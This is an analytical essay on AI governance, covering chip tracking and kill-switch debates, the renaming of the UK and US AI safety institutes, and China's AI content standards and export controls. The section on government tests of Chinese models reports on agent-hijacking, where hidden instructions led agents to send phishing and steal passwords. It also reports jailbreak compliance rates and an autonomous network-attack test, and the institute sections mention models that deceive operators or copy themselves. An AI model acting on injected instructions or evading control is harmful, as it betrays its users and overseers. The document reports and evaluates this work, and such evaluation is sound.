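On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology. Days later a senior American official told Bloomberg that the US government was exploring better location tracking for chips. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for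 AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) connects this with a plan to curtail smuggling and keep American technology dominant.

Nvidia denied the charge in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025), writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that hackers could use such features too. Nvidia also aimed the statement at Americans, some of whom had suggested adding kill switches to exported chips.

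The Chinese government's worry was reasonable, because any government would hesitate to build its data centres on chips that a rival's legislature wanted to track, even if nothing had yet been built into the H20. But the complaint also suited its plan to move Chinese companies away from American chips, and it came about two weeks after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume. Chinese officials most likely used a real security concern to support an industrial policy they already had.

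By then Nvidia had built something close to what its critics wanted. In December 2025 it announced optional software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that data centre operators could install to monitor their chips, including their location. On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the software's records are used in audits by the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

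Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips, about a sixth of the number of H200s then waiting in Hong Kong. Even so, in less than a year, and without Congress passing any legislation, an optional tool for managing equipment had become a condition of doing business and a source of records for a government.

### Objections and replies

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in chips that many important systems depend on. Supporters reply that the chips already have the security features the checks would use, and already transmit plenty of data about temperature and power use. This reply is fairly convincing for a chip that only signs a random number, since an attacker who broke the check would gain little power over the chip. It does not address a shut-off mechanism, which an attacker could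 use to disable a whole data centre. A central register of every advanced chip's location would also be an attractive target.

The CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not stop a manufacturer from adding such a mechanism or a later law from requiring one.

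Foreign buyers might also turn to other suppliers. China's reaction partly supports this, though its government was already looking for reasons to buy at home. Buyers elsewhere may object less to the checks. Richard Rudometkin sells Nvidia servers for International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he complains that the new licence rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but promises to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helps customers get approval. This roughly matches the prediction by the Act's supporters that buyers will accept a check in exchange for easier access to chips.

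The hardest objection to answer is that location checks could later be used to monitor customers. The search power in the Patriot Act shows how widely agencies can use a tool once they have it, and Fleet Intelligence already tracks the health of machines and verifies their integrity as well as locating chips. Designers mainly reply that the location is only approximate, that anyone can inspect the specifications, and that the owner can run the checks. Each of these helps, but an owner who will lose access to chips by refusing the checks has little control.

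### Designs that would limit the tool to its purpose

A chip sends the same signed reply whether the person asking wants to verify a treaty, enforce an embargo or watch a customer, so any difference between these uses has to come from the rest of the system.

| Use | Whose chips must answer | What the checker needs to learn | Who runs the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on training runs | Every member's, including American ones | How many chips each site has, and what they trained | The members jointly, or a body they all trust |
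| Trade embargo | Exported chips | Whether each chip is in a permitted country | The exporting government or its companies |
| Surveillance of customers | Any | Who uses the chips, when and for what | Whoever wants to watch |

The Chip Security Act fits the second row. It applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, as wanting exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". To meet that goal, the server could report only whether a chip is in a permitted country and then delete the timings. This would protect customers better than a promise to use detailed records properly, because officials could not reuse the deleted data.

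The chip's software should also send only the signed reply. Open code would let owners confirm this and notice if an update made it send anything else. Nvidia deserves credit for making Fleet Intelligence open source. Congress could then ban remote shut-offs, so that anyone who wanted one would have to change the law in public.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another check, which uses a central register of serial numbers and owners rather than signals from the chip. Officials would pick a chip from the register at random and give the owner a day or two to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chip to China would struggle to comply. The request would reveal little about an honest owner's business beyond what the register already held, but embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

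A treaty would need a different design, with more information and a less partisan checker. The Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. A list of who uses which chips would also be useful to an agency for surveillance. Some researchers go further and propose a secure processor that would enforce agreed rules inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary. Such a processor would also give whoever set the rules far more power over the chip's owner.

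Avellar and Grunewald hope that export enforcement will let governments test methods that a treaty could use later. The engineering would probably carry over, but China may not trust the checks, because so far it has encountered them only as an American measure against it, and because Nvidia owns the servers for its delay-based system. American companies could start to change this by running the same checks on the chips in their own data centres and publishing the totals. The servers would cost a few million dollars a year, so cost would be a weak reason to refuse.

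## Government AI safety institutes and their change of mission

A location check on a chip doesn't show what anyone has built with it. That requires testing the finished model, which hardly anyone in government could do in June 2023. Britain's technology ministry then employed one AI researcher, according to UK AISI (2024). AI safety advocates wanted governments to have their own testers, so that officials did not have to take a company's word for what its models could do. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes in November 2023, and both recruited from the AI safety community. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

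### The original missions

The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million to spend. The technology ministry's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Staff would test advanced models for four things:

- help with misuse, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons
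- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- weak safeguards that an attacker could break
- abilities that might cause people to lose control of a model, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself or resisting attempts to intervene

Loss of control was the AI safety community's most distinctive worry. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, acknowledged that some of the risks were contentious and quoted the wartime codebreaker I.J. Good's remark that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

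The institute could issue warnings, but it was not a regulator and had no say over model releases. It would not declare any model safe. Its access to models depended on pledges from the companies.

Safety researchers had a much more direct part in this than in the chip controls. The *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* lists staff from DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations that work on AI risk: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. One early partner was ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests frontier systems for catastrophic risks. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. But intelligence officials were also involved from the first months. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* shows that the advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, head of the signals intelligence agency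 GCHQ, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano.

The Biden administration put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 it made Paul Christiano head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, and had run the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models with people's intentions (FedScoop). But CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI's Head of AI Safety* (2024) described his new job as designing tests of AI abilities "relevant to national security". Security was therefore already a large part of the American institute's work a year before its name changed.

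### The new names

The international summits on AI changed their names first. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The network linking the institutes began in Seoul as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

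On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Donelan's successor Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. A new criminal misuse team at the institute would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

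The founding paper had defined "AI security" narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack and theft. In the new name, "security" meant protecting the country from people who use AI. That meaning covers weapons, hacking and fraud, but fits poorly with accidents and loss of control, which may involve no attacker.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change" and told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities its staff had "always focused on". That seems inconsistent with the 2023 paper, which included bias and discrimination under one of its four subjects for testing. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in the ministry were dealing with bias. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", so he was still considering loss of control. Freedom of speech had never been one of the institute's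 listed subjects, so ruling it out was probably meant to reassure American politicians who associated AI safety with censorship.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that association explicit on 3 June 2025, when the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He too was alleging co-optation, in his case by the previous administration. The statement then assigned the centre tasks that mostly concern national security.

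| | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute, 2025 | US centre, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Avoid surprises for the UK and humanity | Understand the most serious risks and keep the country safe | Help industry test and improve commercial AI, and keep it secure |
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of control | One of four priorities | Still under study | Not mentioned |
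| Harm to society | One of four priorities | Bias dropped, manipulation kept | Not mentioned |
| Ordinary crime | Cybercrime | Fraud and child abuse images added | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | No distinction by country | Test models "wherever they come from" | Compare American and "adversary" models, and track their adoption |
| Role abroad | Lay foundations for international governance | Work with allies | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules and secure American dominance of standards |

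In 2024, Raimondo said the American institute's mission was to "mitigate the risks of AI and harness its benefits". The new list still covers part of the first aim, and the phrase "such as" before its examples of demonstrable risks leaves room for others. But the duty to resist foreign regulation is new, and it sets the centre against something many safety advocates want. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. That seems right for the American body, but the British change was much smaller.

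### Tests of Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. The first, published on 30 September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

Two of the tests were clearly about safety. One tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The other test used jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model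 answers when it should refuse. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Other results were about competition. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best model. The model used in the cost comparison, GPT-5 mini according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

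The centre also measured political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Propaganda in a widely used model is reasonable to study, and the British institute's original remit would have covered it, but the centre looked only for the Chinese government's slant.

Lutnick used the report to advertise American AI. He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result gives buyers a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's agents. The jailbreaking result matters less than it seems, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone who runs one on their own computers can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak.

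The later evaluations measured different things:

| Model and date of publication | General ability | Hacking ability | Hijacking or safeguards | Cost | Political content | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
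| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The December report was the least like a safety assessment. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. It also found that few people had downloaded the model. The report included no test of whether anyone could hijack the model or get past its safeguards.

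The May report was mainly about how far behind China was. CAISI compared models using a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and fits both so that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. On a task where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a gap of two months.

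The centre chose its tests before it had the results, which makes it less likely that the government was simply marking down a rival. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, a finding Lutnick is unlikely to have wanted. CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also included results favourable to a Chinese company. It found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. However, the model never refused when testers asked it to develop working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did.

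So the centre's technical work seems honest, and by mid-2026 it had moved back towards safety. Politics influenced what the centre had to test and how ministers presented the results more than the work itself. NIST's announcement mentions a duty to publish evaluations of Chinese models but no matching duty for American ones. The emphasis on how far China lags also leaves out part of the danger, because a model eight months behind the frontier may still be able to help an attacker. In a June 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that officials should ask what Chinese systems can do, "not just how far behind they are".

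*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models and tested whether it could attack a company network by itself. It was published on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the model's weights. Testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. But it completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, which shows that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had got it inside.

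### What stayed the same

The British institute (UK AISI) says it still tests leading models before companies release them and has more than £15 million for research grants. According to techUK (2025), its May 2025 research agenda covers the autonomous behaviour of models, disruption to society and the manipulation of opinion. Bias is therefore the main subject it lost. In 2023 the government promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show a continuing need.

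The American centre stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with companies, which still give it unusually good access. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which shows what the models can do even where they would normally refuse. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the centre a role in a voluntary framework for testing frontier models.

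Loss of control is the large exception. None of the five evaluations of Chinese models reported whether a model would deceive its operators or try to copy itself. The centre may study loss of control in private, but its published task list and results do not include it.

Whether this counts as co-optation depends on the country. In Britain, ministers and safety researchers still wanted most of the same tests. In the United States, the government took over an office that safety advocates had helped to build and gave it commercial and diplomatic work they had not asked for, though it kept many of the tests they had asked for.

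### Safety standards and military use

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the trouble started well before the renaming and that the AI safety community was partly responsible. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts from how engineers judge whether a dangerous technology is safe enough. During the Cold War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that the risk of death from nuclear power should not exceed about 1 in 10,000 per person per year. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

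No government has set such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own. They say these groups borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering, gave them looser meanings, and cited an arms race with China and "existential" risk as reasons to move quickly. On this account, armed forces can then adopt AI that older standards would have ruled out, and adversaries can exploit its flaws. Here the AI safety community is co-opting the argument of safety engineers, who have lost control of it.

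When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, it also announced new work with the defence ministry's laboratory and an agreement between the government and Anthropic. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned that superficial checks could give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready". Khlaaf also called for evaluators with no industry partnerships.

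They are right about the missing thresholds. The British founding paper explains that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and the GLM-5.2 assessment sets no acceptable rate of hijacking or refusal. A defence ministry could cite such a report as proof of scrutiny even though nobody had judged the model good enough for military use.

Their case against the safety community is weaker. They largely treat the community and the AI companies as one group that wants faster military adoption, although many of the community's members want AI development to slow down or stop. They also consider many claims about AI's abilities to be hype, which is hard to maintain after the 2026 hacking tests. But those tests support their concern about reliability, because the best models completed the simulated attack in only six or seven attempts out of ten. That success rate is frightening when the model is used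 for attacks, but it is far too low for a system that helps soldiers choose targets.

### The language of a race

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is more concerned with rules that governments never make. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that winning the race makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. And without oversight, both countries are more exposed to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and eventually systems that nobody can control.

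The centre's measurements only partly support the first point. With a lead of roughly eight months, an American advance does not stay exclusive for long, which is a small benefit for giving up rules that might have protected people for decades. But the United States was still ahead in May 2026, and a government could reasonably want to stay eight months ahead for as long as possible, so Abiri's argument has to rest more on the other two assumptions. The American centre's instruction to resist foreign rules is a good example of the thinking Abiri criticises, because it treats regulation in other countries as a threat to American leadership.

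### Whether the security framing saved the institutes

The best reply to both critiques is that the institutes still exist. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that the American institute was helping to carry out. His administration linked AI safety with censorship, and the institute was an obvious target because it had "safety" in its name and a well-known alignment researcher among its leaders. Recast as a centre for security and innovation, it kept its place in government and its agreements with companies. When models capable of serious hacking arrived in 2026, the government already had people who could evaluate them. Britain had needed about a year to hire its first 30 researchers, so a government that closed its institute could not have replaced it quickly.

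The evidence that the new wording saved the American institute is only circumstantial. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also saw the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credits that continuity to support from both parties, industry and the public, which might have saved the office under its old name. The case that wording mattered is weaker still for Britain, where the institute had a promise of long-term funding and no comparable opponents in government.

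Much of the criticism also still applies, even though the institutes survived. Khlaaf and Myers West want someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, which neither institute has the authority to do. Abiri wants binding rules, but the American centre is a voluntary partner of industry with orders to oppose such rules abroad. For safety advocates, the change of mission was probably still better than closure, because tests of hacking and biological risks are useful whatever Lutnick's reasons for wanting them. Advocates lost little from the change in Britain. In the United States they kept a capable testing office, but its published mission no longer includes the danger that had brought many of them into the field.

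## AI safety rules in China and control of information

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", the two words Britain's ministers had to choose between when they renamed their institute. It can mean protection against an AI system escaping human control, hackers entering a network, or a chatbot breaking a political taboo, and only the context shows which. Where the meaning is unclear, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, translates it as "safety/security" (Sheehan (2024), *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*).

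One Chinese national standard has two English titles. Its drafters called it "Basic security requirements", but the translators at CSET preferred "safety" because they thought it dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. Most of the standard's detail concerns what chatbots may say, but someone who saw only the CSET title might take it for the kind of rule that AI safety advocates have campaigned for.

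The same ambiguity affects foreign praise for Chinese safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on *anquan*. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, thought it showed "a surprising consensus" with American developers on safeguards, and Jack Clark of Anthropic later wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes both and urges caution, because ten of the 17 companies also contributed to the standard on chatbots. That overlap proves little by itself, since a company can censor its chatbot and still worry about losing control of a model.

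### What a developer must do

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. They must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

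China requires a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which could describe almost any popular chatbot. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service in serious cases. Apps that only call a filed model register with a local office instead. By 31 October 2026, developers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

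The detailed instructions are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the standard with two English titles. It asks developers to do the following:

1. Sample every source of training data, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. Build a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, and update it weekly.
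3. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and update them monthly. In a sample of at least 1,000, 90% of the model's answers must be free of every risk.
4. Write 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The model has to give acceptable answers to these, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse every sensitive question.

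The standard is formally a recommendation, and developers run the tests themselves. But *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft, says that developers must submit their keyword list and test questions when they file, and that the authorities then run their own tests. Provincial officials often want higher scores than the text requires. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aim for a 97% refusal rate.

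### What the 31 risks cover

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum test questions for each | Minimum keywords for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets | 20 | None |
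| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 | None |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 | None |

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or threats to stability. Rules against pornography and incitement to violence exist almost everywhere, but officials can interpret some of the other entries broadly. China Media Project describes sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. In those samples, academic research or public art could count as "terrorism and extremism", and Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity".

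Accidents get much less attention. They appear in the two entries on inaccurate and useless answers and in the one on harm to health. A developer with 2,000 questions needs only 20 on harm to health, so a model could fail all 20 and still score 99%. A model that failed all 50 questions on separatism could also pass this test, but the keyword filter and the refusal test also cover separatism.

No entry mentions weapons, cyberattacks, or models that deceive their operators or copy themselves, though a request for help with a weapon might fall under terrorism. The standard directs developers to look for back doors and block malicious inputs, but these measures do more to protect the model from attackers than to prevent it from causing harm.

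The drafters knew about these dangers. A forerunner of the standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), included one sentence telling developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It included no tests for these risks. Bit Wise notes that the draft national standard, released three months later, left the sentence out. The final versions of China's first AI security standards kept the focus on current harms, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

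### Three governments and one vocabulary

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, ask why governments that all talk about AI safety write such different rules. Securitisation theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as a threat, but explains less about what officials do next. Guo and Zhang think each system responds to these concerns with the kind of work it already does.

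Guo and Zhang collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a 15-word window along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. From these records, Guo and Zhang built a network for each government and measured which terms had the most links and which were linked to other well-connected terms. They also scored how strongly other words were associated with "safety", or with *anquan* in Chinese. The score for two words is ln[p(both) ÷ (p(first) × p(second))] ÷ −ln p(both), where p is the share of windows containing them. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together.

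| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Term best linked to other central terms | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| Word most closely tied to safety | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make more reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this difference "structural incommensurability". Diplomats from all three can sign the same text on AI safety, but their governments then apply it to different things.

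The word scores are weaker evidence than they look because some are based on very few uses. If the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word appears in about 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 of the American windows, which suggests that the texts used it once. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or about nine uses. Nearly all of those windows also contain *anquan*, but fewer than 6% of the windows with *anquan* contain "stability". Chinese officials usually write about *anquan* without mentioning stability, so Guo and Zhang's statement that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order" goes too far.

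The paper's finding that content, labelling and service providers are central to the Chinese network is more convincing, because the 2023 measures and the standard have the same emphasis. The paper also acknowledges that policy texts may differ from enforcement.

### Severe risks in newer Chinese documents

Scientists brought concern about severe AI risks into Chinese policy. In 2021 Wen Gao, a Peking University dean who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people. He and his co-authors argued that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Andrew Yao, China's most respected computer scientist, gave similar warnings. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that many such speeches were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted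 abroad, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. Chinese leaders do listen to scientists, but the one-child policy, which scientists helped shape, shows that they may act on that advice in harmful ways.

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", but here the leaders probably had in mind something like an industrial disaster. Sheehan found the phrase in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosafety, while AI-generated content came up in a separate section.

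China's cybersecurity standards committee and its computer emergency centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the new version adds warnings that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It recommends keeping dangerous weapons data out of training, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" in case people start to lose control of a system. For open-weight models, it asks only for better assessment of the flaws they pass on.

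The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into standards faster than the United States would. This fits what happened with the first version, when the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it within four months of its release. But the standards they report as already in force cover the labelling of AI-generated content. A later revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI without adding any legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

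China also has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of work by well-connected advocates such as Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. China's AI safety community has access to officials, so in Gamson's terms it is an accepted group, but it has gained few binding rules on the dangers it warns about.

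### China's proposals to the world

Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called AI risk a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore, and warned against "disorderly competition". He wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and said the technology must not become a "game for the rich", according to AI Safety in China. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025.

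These proposals also suit Chinese diplomacy. A central role for the UN would make it harder for the United States and its allies to write the rules without China, an outcome Chinese officials have often feared. The demand for wide access to AI is also a complaint about American chip controls. Sheehan made a similar point about the declaration China signed at Britain's 2023 summit, which imposed no new requirements and kept China involved in international discussions. None of this shows that the fear of losing control of AI is insincere, since a party that wants to control everything important in the country has an obvious reason to worry about machines that nobody can control.

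### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposal would ban 14 and restrict 26, according to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

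China's commerce ministry justified its proposed AI export controls partly by the risk of misuse, citing AI systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves and so threaten critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, connects this with officials' worry about the hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement.

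Concern about misuse partly explains these export rules. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for attackers and cut them off, which it can't do once a customer has a copy. This is a safety reason to control copies but not online access. Easier licensing for open-source exports is much harder to justify on safety grounds, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. An export list also doesn't address misuse inside China.

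The industrial reason explains more of the list, because the proposal also covers solar technology and the design of stacked AI chips, neither of which can produce malware. The analysts quoted in the Global Times say the revision will help prevent "the outflow of core technologies", and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also mentions protecting them. In July, Reuters had reported that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The exemptions also suit an industrial policy, because they let Chinese companies keep winning customers abroad with cheap online services.

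This makes the draft a rough counterpart of the American chip rules, and a weak case of co-optation for the same reason: the ministry called preventing misuse only one of its aims, and state media spoke openly about protecting technology. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that the revision was routine and aimed at no country. That claim is harder to believe during a technology contest with the United States.

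### Censorship, or the means to manage severe risks

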